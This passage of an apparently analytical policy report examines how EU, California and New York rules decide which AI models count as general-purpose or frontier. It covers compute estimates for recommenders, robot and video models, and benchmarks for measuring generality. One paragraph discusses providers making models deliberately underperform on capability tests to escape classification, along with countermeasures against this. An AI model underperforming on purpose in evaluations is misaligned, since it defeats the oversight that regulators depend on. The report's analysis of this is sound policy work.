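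The provider of a weather model can safely treat it as outside the definition without telling anyone, because the model does not meet the criterion and does not take instructions in ordinary language. The decision is much harder for a language-generating model above 10^25 FLOP, particularly one built on a general base model. Its provider would be wise to notify the Commission unless tests on a wide range of unrelated tasks clearly show that the model is narrow. A provider that decides its model is outside the definition should record its reasons and test results before release. The Act does not require this, but a dated record would be far more convincing than one assembled after an investigation begins.

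Regulators both gain and lose when providers decide, without telling them, that the definition does not cover a model. The Commission's small evaluation unit would waste time if it had to issue a decision on every chess engine and weather model. But the Commission sees only the claims that providers bring to it, so it can count the rebuttals it accepts or rejects but not the providers that wrongly decided the definition did not apply to them. Those providers also had a financial reason to reach that conclusion.

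### "Foundation model" in California and New York

The American definitions depend more on how the developer made the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets three conditions for a foundation model: it must be trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same three conditions in almost identical words, and a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirms that they are in the final law.

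The original version of New York's RAISE Act did not require a frontier model to be a foundation model. Its definition started with any "artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. That wording could have covered a very large weather model. The amendment made the definition less over-inclusive by adding the foundation model requirement, and it left the compute figure unchanged.

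A model is covered only if it meets all three conditions, so a developer needs to show only that it fails one. The American definitions, however, do not require a model to perform tasks competently. A provider in Europe could argue that its model attempts many tasks but does few of them well. That argument would not help in California or New York if the developer designed the model for general use and trained it on broad data.

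The tests could produce different results for a transcription model with unexpected abilities. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a single model to transcribe meetings. The company trains it on recorded speech, and also on books, websites and computer code so that it will recognise names and technical terms. The company sells only transcripts. During testing, its engineers find that the model can also answer spoken questions, write working code and translate documents.

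In the EU, this is probably a general-purpose model. The Commission's transcription example does not help the company, because it applies only to a model that does nothing else competently. The training data are broad and the model seems adaptable, but in California and New York the company can argue that it designed the model for one kind of output. If a court agreed, the model would not be a foundation model, and the company would have no duties under either state's law for this model. A state's lawyers could reply that training on such varied material was a design choice that favoured general output. Neither statute's definition includes examples that would settle the point.

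If the company had trained the model only on recorded speech and found no other useful abilities, the model would be outside all three laws. The laws can give different results because the EU test covers abilities the developer never intended, while the American definitions give weight to the developer's intention.

### Measuring generality

Burden and colleagues propose a way to replace the words "wide range" and "competently" with test scores. They start from a list of 14 mental abilities based on research into human intelligence and choose the four that they consider most relevant:

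- attention and search, which means finding the relevant information in a larger body of material;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

An evaluator first decides exactly what to test, including any tools the model can use, because a calculator or web search can extend its abilities. The evaluator then excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. These instructions can be written, spoken or given as a few worked examples. Finally, the evaluator tests the remaining models on each of the four abilities and combines the scores.

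Burden and colleagues recommend testing the model with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows detailed written rules to rate how much of each ability a question requires. A tested model's score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. When calculating the score at a given level, the evaluator leaves out questions that require a higher level of another ability, so that poor arithmetic, for example, does not lower a model's score for comprehension.

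They applied the method to scores for 15 language models. Averaged across the abilities, the scores ranged from 0.57 for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 5.33 for OpenAI's o1. Whether the average was an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean made little difference, because most of the models were about equally strong in every ability. The pass mark mattered much more. Eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose at a pass mark of 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

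Burden and colleagues leave the choice of pass mark to the authorities, but they suggest that 4.0 fits regulators' expectations well. Their own results count against it. They write that this mark would include GPT-4o, which people generally regard as general-purpose, but their average score for it is 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B, which took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, scores 3.73 and would also fail. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scores 4.13 and would pass. Even a pass mark of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 2.30, although people used it for a huge variety of tasks.

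These results suggest that the score mainly measures how difficult a problem a model can solve. That helps in judging whether a model is weak for its compute, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is narrow. Burden and colleagues also propose calibrating the scale against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. On that scale, a pass mark of 4.0 would require an ability found in about one person in 10,000, which is much more than "competently" normally means.

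The 15 models also include no transcription, chess, weather or image model, so the results do not show how well the scores separate narrow models from general ones. The earlier step, which excludes any model that cannot take flexible instructions, would mostly decide those cases. A chess engine or an image upscaler would fail it. The meeting-transcription model would pass if it reliably followed spoken requests, and the evaluator would then test its reasoning and comprehension through speech.

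The Commission has said it may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models in future. If it does, providers that want to stay outside the definition will have a reason to make their models perform badly. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test conditions to prevent this, as well as reworded questions and checks that the model has not already seen the answers. To test a claim that a model is narrow, the evaluator should also try every kind of input the model accepts and give it worked examples of unfamiliar tasks, since a model that doesn't respond to a written request may still do the task when shown examples.

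## Recommender, self-driving and robotics models

Chess engines and weather models are easy to classify under the legal definition, but models that choose videos and adverts, drive cars or control robots can be harder. Although these models also do one kind of job, companies now train some of them on thousands of chips, and some driving and robot models start from a general model that can already read, write and interpret pictures.

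Public estimates have covered these systems poorly. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, only seven of which were trained on neither language nor text. Robotics was more common among another 86 models that looked large but whose compute they could not confirm.

### The compute behind recommenders

A recommender predicts how a user will respond to an item, and a platform uses the predictions to fill a feed or pick an advert. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published enough about its system, OneRec, to allow an estimate. According to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the company trained it on 720 GPUs at 23.7% of their peak speed and got through about 18 billion examples a day. The version with 0.935 billion parameters stopped improving much after about 100 billion examples, which is 5.6 days, or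 480,000 seconds. Kuaishou calls the chips only "flagship GPUs". If they were as fast as Nvidia's H100, the hardware formula gives:

720 × 480,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.237 ≈ 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the European systemic-risk threshold. The architecture formula would give an answer nearly fifty times too low here. OneRec produces only three tokens per example, so 100 billion examples make 300 billion tokens, and 6 × P × D comes to 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The result is too low mainly because it leaves out the about 400 positions encoding the user's history, which the model must process before it produces those three tokens.

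Kuaishou keeps training the model on live data. If all 720 chips kept working at the same rate, the total training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little under two years. The Commission counts a provider's later training towards the same model, so a modest recommender could cross the threshold without a large training run.

Other published systems are smaller still or too thinly described to total:

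- LinkedIn's engineers, in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), used roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per run when they tested how their feed model scales.
- For *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of how far ad-ranking models can grow, engineers used 128 H100s. At 25% utilisation, those chips would need about ten years to reach 10^25.
- In *TokenMixer-Large* (2026), engineers working on the video app Douyin describe a ranking model with 15 billion parameters in offline tests and 7 billion in live use.

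Meta's advertising model, GEM, is the most likely exception. Meta (2026) trains it on several thousand of the latest GPUs at 20% to 25% utilisation and has quadrupled its training FLOP in twelve months. The total can't be calculated without the length of a run, but GEM could plausibly reach the threshold. A hypothetical cluster of 4,000 H100s at 22.5% utilisation would take about 130 days to perform 10^25 operations, and one with chips two and a half times as fast would take 52. GEM's real total could be well above or below 10^25.

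Companies have a financial incentive to build larger recommenders. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that enlarging an ad recommender from 30 million to 320 million parameters raised its revenue gain over the existing system from 2.13% to 4.43%. Better designs can reduce the compute needed. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Kuaishou's newer design matched the older one's prediction error with a tenth of the FLOP. But companies may use the saved compute to scale up. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said a more efficient design should let the company put more data and compute into future ranking models, according to the trade site PPC Land.

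### Robot and driving models inherit compute

Nvidia makes a family of "world models" called Cosmos, which predict how a scene will change, such as what a robot's camera would see after its arm moves. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives the number of tokens used in training, so the architecture formula applies. The model has two halves of equal size, one that handles language and understands images and one that generates pictures, video, sound and robot movements. Each token passes through only one half, so P in the formula is half the total number of parameters.

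Both halves start from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The European Commission counts the compute used to train reused weights, so Nvidia would have to add the base model's compute to its own. The table is based on the assumption that Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for two unnamed small language models in the annex to the Commission's guidelines.

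| | Cosmos 3 Nano | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters each token passes through | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens Nvidia used to train the generating half | 33.45 trillion | 19.76 trillion |
| Compute for that training | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Base model, if it used 36 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Total | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Nvidia's further training of the language half adds little compute. For Super, the main stage was two passes over 22 million examples of at most 16,000 tokens each, which took no more than 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute used to generate the simulated driving and robot scenes that Nvidia then published does not count toward the total, but the compute its own models used to write captions for private videos probably does.

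Counting only Nvidia's own training, Super would be far below the threshold. With the base model's training included, it may be just above, but the estimate is too rough to tell. Including the base model's compute has a larger effect when the base is a frontier model. Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini 2.0, and Waymo built EMMA, a research model for driving, on an earlier Gemini. If the base model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, any model built from its weights is above the threshold before its developer trains it on any robot or driving data.

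A driving model could also reach 10^25 FLOP by training only on driving data. Suppose a company trains a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch on video from seven cameras, the number in one of Nvidia's driving data sets, and divides the video into tokens as Cosmos 3 does at its highest resolution. Each hour of driving yields about 136 million tokens, so training would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 1.2 million hours of driving. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving twelve hours a day, would record that much in under two months, so a company with such a fleet, unlike a transcription company, would not run out of training data.

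### Applying the definition

OneRec is outside the EU definition however long Kuaishou trains it. It outputs a short code that identifies a video, so it generates none of the kinds of content in the Commission's criterion, and it can only be used for recommending. The recommender works with these codes, which Kuaishou produces from each video's caption, speech and pictures using a vision-language model. It does not contain that model's weights, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train helper models.

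The same reasoning covers GEM if predicting responses to adverts is all it can do well. Meta calls GEM a "foundation model", the term that California and New York use for the models they regulate, but GEM would still have to meet the three conditions in their laws. Meta also uses GEM to improve its other advertising models (Meta, 2025). If it does so by distillation, GEM's compute does not count towards theirs.

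Recommenders may not stay so easy to classify. Longport, an investor news service, reported that Meta has begun using a language model to reason about adverts and users' preferences when choosing which adverts to consider. For a recommender like that, as for a robot model built on a general one, the question is how much of the base model's ability remains.

The driving model trained from scratch is as narrow as a chess engine. It turns camera images into steering and speed, takes no open-ended instructions and generates no language. If it were trained with 10^25 FLOP, a threshold based on compute alone would clearly be wrong to include it, but the definition excludes it.

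Cosmos 3 is almost certainly general-purpose. It answers questions in ordinary language as well as making images and video from text, and Nvidia presents it as a "general-purpose backbone" for machines that act in the physical world. Specialised training did not narrow its abilities. On Nvidia's tests of visual reasoning, Super scored 79.3 for driving, against 40.7 for the Qwen model it started from, and 73.7 for general tasks, against 72.8. Nvidia deliberately preserved this breadth by mixing some of the general training data into the specialised training, in a ratio of one part to four. It also kept the language half frozen while training the generating half on video, so that stage could not erase any language ability.

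### When a model built on a general one is still narrow

Nvidia also turned Nano into a controller for one type of robot arm, using 350 hours of recordings of the arm at work. The controller takes a short written instruction and camera images and predicts the arm's next 32 movements. It outscored π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, by 39.7 to 28.1 on a test of robot control. The controller began as the full Nano model, whose language half could already hold a conversation, and a developer can build a product that looks this narrow without removing that half.

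The legal position depends partly on who specialises the model. When the original provider does it, the European Commission regards the result as a later stage of the same model. On that reading, Nvidia could not treat the arm controller as a separate narrow model while Nano was on the market.

A robotics company that adapts someone else's model usually has no duties as a model provider, because it becomes one only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. One pass over the 350 hours of arm recordings would use very roughly 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so even a hundred passes would use about half a percent of the compute Nvidia spent on Nano. The company that supplied the general model keeps the duties for it.

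A company that adapts a model using more than a third of the original's training compute becomes the provider of the new model. If the original was classified as having systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission even if the new model is only used to drive lorries. Low-risk models are most likely to be wrongly included in this way, because they inherit the original's classification. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

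A model with general abilities does not become narrow when a product hides them, whether that product is a car or a customer-service app. When a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own product, the Commission considers the model to be on the market once the product is. A car whose screen accepts only a destination could therefore contain a general-purpose model.

A claim that a model is narrow is believable when its general abilities are gone. Long training on steering data alone may destroy them, but the developer would have to check by giving the finished model written questions and tasks unrelated to driving. Distillation leaves less doubt. A company can use a large general model to teach a small one that has only ever learned to drive, and install only the small one in the car. The small model has no language ability to begin with, and under the Commission's rules the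 compute used to train the large one then does not count.

### What harm these systems can do

A narrow recommender or driving model cannot explain how to make a nerve agent or write an attack on a power grid. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess four risks, and only harmful manipulation fits recommenders at all closely. OneRec handles about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's two main apps and increased the time users spent on them by 0.54% and 1.24%. A platform that used such a system to favour one side's videos before an election could influence millions of people.

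Training compute is a poor guide to the danger from a recommender's influence. LinkedIn's feed experiments used at most about a millionth of 10^25 FLOP. A recommender's influence depends on the size of its audience and the goal its owner sets for it, so a small model with a hundred million users matters more than a huge one with none. EU law also limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and recommenders were influencing what people read long before such models existed.

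Driving models can cause fatal crashes. Most crashes have only a few victims, but a faulty update could introduce the same error into every car in a fleet on the same day. Even if the resulting crashes counted as a single incident with enough victims, ordinary driving errors would not meet the American definition of catastrophic risk, which covers help with weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control. A robot that injures the person beside it is even further from meeting that definition.

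### The case for leaving these harms to other laws

Other laws already deal with most of this. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess every year how their services, including their recommenders, affect elections, public debate, health and children, and then reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for an independent audit and offer a version of their recommendations that does not depend on profiling the user. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage for breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These duties depend on audience size, which is much more closely related to the harm than training compute is.

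A manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car in the EU, and regulators can test how the car behaves on the road. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, the AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk products directly to toys and medical devices but relies on vehicle law to set them for cars. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery, a category that includes many industrial robots, into the same group as cars.

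Supporters of an exemption can therefore argue that frontier AI duties would add paperwork without making anyone safer. An evaluation for biological weapons does not test whether a car brakes for a child. The duties would also take up the time of officials who have more dangerous models to examine. This argument is convincing for recommenders and purpose-built driving models, and the legal definition already rightly excludes them.

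It is weaker for robots, partly because the AI requirements for safety components are not yet in the machinery rules. Mayer Brown notes that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Until it does, robot makers must follow the general machinery rules but not those AI requirements.

The larger weakness is that sector laws regulate a product in its intended use. An official approving a car has no reason to ask whether the model inside can write malicious code, or what a thief could do with its weights. Those questions matter only if the model is general, and world models have been moving in that direction. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (January 2025) described models that were mainly visual, predicting video from earlier video and a description of what happens next. Seventeen months later, Cosmos 3 combined language, images, video, sound and action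 in one system, and Nvidia published the weights for anyone to adapt. Combining them makes engineering sense, because a robot that can reason about a scene and predict the result of its own movements should need fewer separate models. Other developers building such robots have the same reason to broaden their models.

An exemption for anything sold as a robot or driving model would cover Cosmos 3 as well as the purpose-built systems. On Nvidia's own general visual-reasoning tests, Cosmos 3 Super scored 73.7, against 77.5 for Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Super's total training compute does exceed 10^25 FLOP, Nvidia would do better to argue that the model is weak for its compute than that it is a robotics model. The tests cover only one kind of ability, and Super's 32-billion-parameter language half is unlikely to match the best models of late 2026 in biology or hacking.

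## Image and video generators above the threshold

Cosmos 3 combines a video generator with a language model, but most commercial video generators only turn a text description, sometimes with a picture, into a clip. These generators are the clearest group of non-language models that the EU's presumption may cover. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, searched for models above 10^25 FLOP. It listed three video generators and found no audio, biology or game-playing models at that scale.

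### Why they count as general-purpose

The European Commission includes text-to-image and text-to-video models in its criterion, though it concedes that they usually have a narrower range of abilities and uses than language models. This is consistent, because the definition requires a wide range of distinct tasks, not the widest range of any model. A text-to-video model can do as many tasks as its users can describe, from making a shoe advert to animating a diagram of a heart valve, while an image upscaler does only one.

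Once a video model counts as general-purpose, the presumption at the next threshold, 10^25 FLOP, applies to it just as it does to a chatbot, but video uses up compute much faster than text. *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's technical report on its video generator, reports that one high-resolution clip of up to 16 seconds becomes about 73,000 tokens, roughly as many as a 200-page book. Much of a video model's compute therefore goes into making pixels consistent, which adds little to the range of things it can do.

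### How Epoch AI judged Sora and Veo

OpenAI has not published the training compute of Sora, and Google has not published that of Veo 2 or Veo 3. When the training compute of a language model is unpublished, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. Video developers rarely report comparable scores, so Epoch AI compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute it put slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that a video model released within a year of Movie Gen and performing worse had probably used less. Sora and Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in user preference tests and on leaderboards, and their developers had more computing power than Meta had used for Movie Gen. Epoch AI concluded that both models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and it listed Veo 3 on the same grounds.

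It labels all three estimates "speculative" and gives no figure for any of them. In its database, Epoch AI uses that label for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. If the best guess for a model were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which includes both the European and American thresholds. Epoch tested its method for language models on models whose compute is known, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It had no video models with known compute to run a similar test on.

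The compute estimate is also uncertain. Meta published the number of samples Movie Gen processed at each stage, so the architecture formula applies. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares every token with every other one. Attention adds little compute for short texts but a great deal for 73,000-token clips, so the table includes it. The calculation treats every clip as full length.

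| Training stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | 6 × P × D | Attention | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution images | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.9 × 10^23 | negligible | 0.9 × 10^23 |
| Low-resolution video | 395 million | 8,192 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.9 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| High-resolution video | 74 million | 73,728 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| All three | | | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

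This is about a third of the threshold, not slightly under it. It leaves out fine-tuning and the separate model that sharpens the picture, but neither is likely to make up the difference. If the lower figure is right, a rival could have used three times Movie Gen's training compute, beaten it in every user test and still stayed below 10^25. Sora and the two Veo models may well be above the threshold, given their developers' resources, but beating Movie Gen is weaker evidence of that than Epoch implies.

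Epoch compared image generators with Stable Diffusion 3, whose developer reported using less than 10^23 FLOP. It also noted that models such as Recraft V3 were near the top of the leaderboards, although their developers probably could not afford a 10^25 FLOP training run. If a company with modest resources can match the best image models, those models probably do not need that much compute. Epoch therefore found no image model above the threshold. General models that also generate images are a separate case, since most of their compute is used for other things.

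Epoch left two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, among the models it could not rule out.

### Newer video models

OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and withdrew developers' access to Sora on 24 September, according to Pickaxe, a software company that tracks video tools. Google still lists Veo 3.1 as its leading Veo model, and its main video announcement of 2026 was Gemini Omni, which shares the Gemini name with its general-purpose models.

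The field has also widened. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a November ranking with at least one model with downloadable weights in the top three for quality. On 25 November the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which took second place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard (杨, 2026, *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*). MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters but uses about 28 billion at a time, and Sand.ai trained it on about three times as much data as the preview version. The launch report doesn't give the training compute.

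Going by those figures, and ignoring the compute used for attention, MAGI-2 with its 28 billion active parameters would need roughly 60 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is more than six times the 9 trillion or so that Meta processed for Movie Gen. A run of that size is possible but would be very large for a start-up like Sand.ai.

If MAGI-2 is below the threshold, a video model's quality is no longer a good indicator of its training compute, and Epoch's method would produce more false positives now than it did in 2025. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super, which may be just above the threshold, is still the best-documented recent generator.

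### Do video models reason?

The simplest argument that a video generator is low-risk is that it writes no explanations or code and cannot act on anything. The most serious challenge to that argument is *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which Google researchers tested whether the company's Veo 3 could solve visual problems that nobody had trained it to solve. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second clip. In one task, the image showed a red circle in a maze, and the instruction was to slide it along the white path to a green circle. The researchers analysed 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored.

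Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes when given ten attempts at each, while Veo 2, which Google had released only a few months earlier, solved 14%. Veo 3 outlined the objects in a picture about as well as Google's image-editing model, but was worse than specialised software at finding edges (0.77 against 0.90). It could complete visual analogies that involved changes of colour or size, but did worse than chance on those that involved reflection or rotation. The researchers concluded that video models are on the way to becoming "unified, generalist vision foundation models".

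Some of that ability may come from the language model that Google's service uses to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot-navigation task from the image alone, so those results can be attributed to the video model.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question with 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts, computer screens and medical images. Six models each made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4. The best model, Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Every model did far better at keeping the picture stable than at following the instructions, where none averaged more than 0.59. Guo and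 colleagues judged the models "not yet reliable" as standalone reasoners. The problem set is small, and one language model did all the grading, but the scores are low enough that modest grading errors would not change the conclusion.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues often counted the best of ten attempts, while Guo and colleagues averaged all six attempts. Best-of-ten better measures what a determined user could get from a model when wrong answers are easy to spot, as in a maze. It greatly overstates what a user could get for a task like a chemical procedure, where anyone who could pick out the one correct video would not need the model.

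Later tests point the same way as Guo's:

- *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) found that Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of its working and reached the right result 1.6% of the time.
- On *VGI-Bench* (2026), published in August, the best video model was Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, with 51.0. Video models often broke the rules of a task or lost track of objects, and seldom corrected a mistake once they had made it.
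- *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a prompt rewriter for Wan2.2, another video model. Its score on one reasoning benchmark rose from 40.26 to 44.48, and rewarding correct solutions produced most of the gain.

A leading video model that can segment photographs, edit pictures and solve mazes on request can do a wide range of visual tasks, which is evidence against calling it narrow. This does not show that the model is dangerous, since finding a way through a 5×5 maze is very far from planning a cyberattack.

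### A video model against the Code's four risks

**Weapons.** To help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, a video model would have to know the procedure and show it accurately. It can produce a convincing scene of gloved hands and glassware, but the procedure shown would probably contain errors. In Guo and colleagues' medical problems, Veo 3 misunderstood the terminology and distorted organs when it only had to zoom in. Better on-screen text could change this, because a model could then display written instructions, with content supplied by the language model that rewrites the prompt. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance reports that its score for short written text rose from 2.00 to 3.57 between versions. A provider should therefore test the whole service for this risk as well as the video model alone.

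**Cyber offence.** A video model produces frames, which can't be run as a program. When Guo and colleagues asked Veo 3 to show a click on a specific part of a computer screen, it showed the click in the wrong place and sometimes invented icons. A faked video of a manager could help an attacker obtain a password, but the attacker would still need another way to do the technical work.

A video generator makes a clip on request and then stops. It has no tools and pursues no goal across requests. It would pose a real risk of loss of control only if a developer used it as the planning component of an agent or a robot, and the risk would then depend mostly on the larger system.

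The case for a low risk of harmful manipulation is weak. MAGI-2 makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound for 0.5 yuan a second, so a full-length clip costs 15 yuan, or about two dollars. Users can supply up to ten pictures, five videos and five sound recordings as references, which helps film-makers but also helps anyone who wants to imitate a politician. Believable footage is a large part of what a manipulation campaign would need, although the model does not choose the audience or spread the clip.

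It is harder to say whether that makes it a *systemic* risk, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and crude fakes can spread widely too. The provider of a leading model could argue that its system adds little to what weaker ones already allow, but it would need evidence, such as a test comparing how often viewers mistake its clips and those of older generators for real footage.

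The same condition matters for sexual images made without consent and for images of child abuse, which the Code also covers. The harm to victims is severe, but models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can cause it too. Epoch found no image generator above the threshold, so the systemic-risk duties do not apply to specialised image generators unless the Commission designates one. Other rules still apply. From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act bans AI systems that make either kind of image, and since August people who publish deepfakes have had to label them, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Companies that offer video generators must also put machine-readable marks in the output.

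These rules work less well once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the marking and the filters. *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型* (魏 and 鲁, 2026) reports that Sand.ai intends to release MAGI-2's weights soon. Assessment before release is one of the main things the systemic-risk duties add, and for an open video model it is the last chance to find problems before users can remove these safeguards.

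A standalone video generator is therefore a good candidate for a low-risk exception on three of the four risks. The fourth, manipulation, matters only under the EU's rules.

### The most advanced of which models?

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with "the most advanced models". The Act does not specify whether these are the best of all models or the best of the same modality. The two readings usually give the same answer for a language model, but they give opposite answers for a video model.

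| Reading | Leading video model, such as Veo 3.1 or Seedance 2.0 | Older video model, such as the first Kling |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all models | Cannot write code and reasons unreliably, so the rebuttal should succeed | Succeeds even more easily |
| Best video models | Among the leaders, so the rebuttal should fail | Far behind the leaders, so the rebuttal could succeed |

On the second reading, there is little room for argument about the leading models. Veo 3.1 scored 3.55 and Seedance 2.0 scored 3.52 on a test in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*. In ByteDance's own comparison, Seedance 2.0 led on instructions that combine several shots, Sora 2 Pro on abstract prompts and Veo 3.1 on human-like motion. The first Kling model, by contrast, scored 0.64 on Guo and colleagues' problems, while Sora 2 scored 1.72.

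The wording slightly favours the first reading. The definition mentions no modality, and the Commission writes of "the level of capabilities" beyond which a model is among the most advanced, as if there were a single scale. The purpose of the rule supports the same reading for the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, since being the best at video does not bring a model closer to posing any of them.

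The objection to the first reading is that it would let practically every specialised video model leave the top tier on request. That seems inconsistent with the Commission's decision to treat these models as general-purpose. It would also ignore deepfakes, the risk for which video quality matters most, since a language model's skill at programming is irrelevant to how convincing a faked speech looks. The Commission also asks providers to describe their model's input and output modalities when they contest a classification, which would allow it to compare models of the same type.

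Annex XIII of the Act supports the second reading more directly. It lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk, including the state of the art in each modality. The annex governs designation, not rebuttal, so it does not settle the question. But the Commission can designate a model after accepting its provider's rebuttal. A video company could therefore win its rebuttal on the first reading because its model cannot code, and then have the model designated on the second because its clips are the most realistic on the market.

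The readings will also converge as general models learn to generate video. If the best model overall can write software and generate video, "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models" include video generation on either reading. A specialised generator might then match that model at video but lack its other capabilities, and the Act does not specify whether matching one capability is enough.

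Until the Commission or a court decides, the provider of a leading video model would be unwise to rely on poor coding and reasoning scores alone, because they address only three of the Code's four risks and not harmful manipulation. The argument has a better chance if the provider also shows that the model's clips deceive people no more often than those of generators well below the threshold. The provider should also explain why the model's training compute is a poor guide to its abilities, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a video model can exceed it by a wide margin just by training on longer, sharper clips.

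## Testing a specialised model's claim to narrow risk

A video generator lacks most of a language model's abilities from the start. A language model sold for one job, such as writing code or summarising medical notes, is harder to judge because its provider has usually built it from a general model. Its risk is narrow only if few of the general model's abilities remain and the specialty is harmless.

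### Four ways to specialise a model

A developer can train a new model from scratch on material from one field. It can also take a general model and continue its pretraining, the main stage of training, on large amounts of text from the field. Fine-tuning is a lighter change that trains a general model on a smaller set of examples of the task. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and use written instructions and filters to keep it on topic.

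| Method | What usually becomes of the general abilities | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on one field | Most never develop | A full list of the training data, and tests on unrelated tasks |
| Continued pretraining | Most survive but may be harder to bring out | The same questions before and after, with sample answers in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Most survive, and behaviour may change far outside the field | The same tests, plus tests of refusals and of conduct on unrelated questions |
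| Instructions and filters | All survive | Attempts to get round the restriction, which show only how well it holds |

A claim that a model is narrow is strongest when the model was trained from scratch on text from one field, but this is rarely plausible for a language model above 10^25 FLOP. A model that uses 70 billion parameters per token would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, and few professions have produced that much text. Models also learn things outside the field from such text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Tests on unrelated tasks are therefore necessary even when the list of training data looks narrow.

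### How much general ability survives

The best evidence on continued pretraining comes from coding and mathematics models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math with the general models they were built from. It counted the questions from 12 public benchmarks that the general model answered correctly and the specialised one got wrong. Forgetting was low to moderate and spread across all kinds of knowledge. The mathematics models forgot more than the coding models, and larger models forgot slightly less than smaller ones. Models near a compute threshold are much larger than these, so their general abilities may survive even better.

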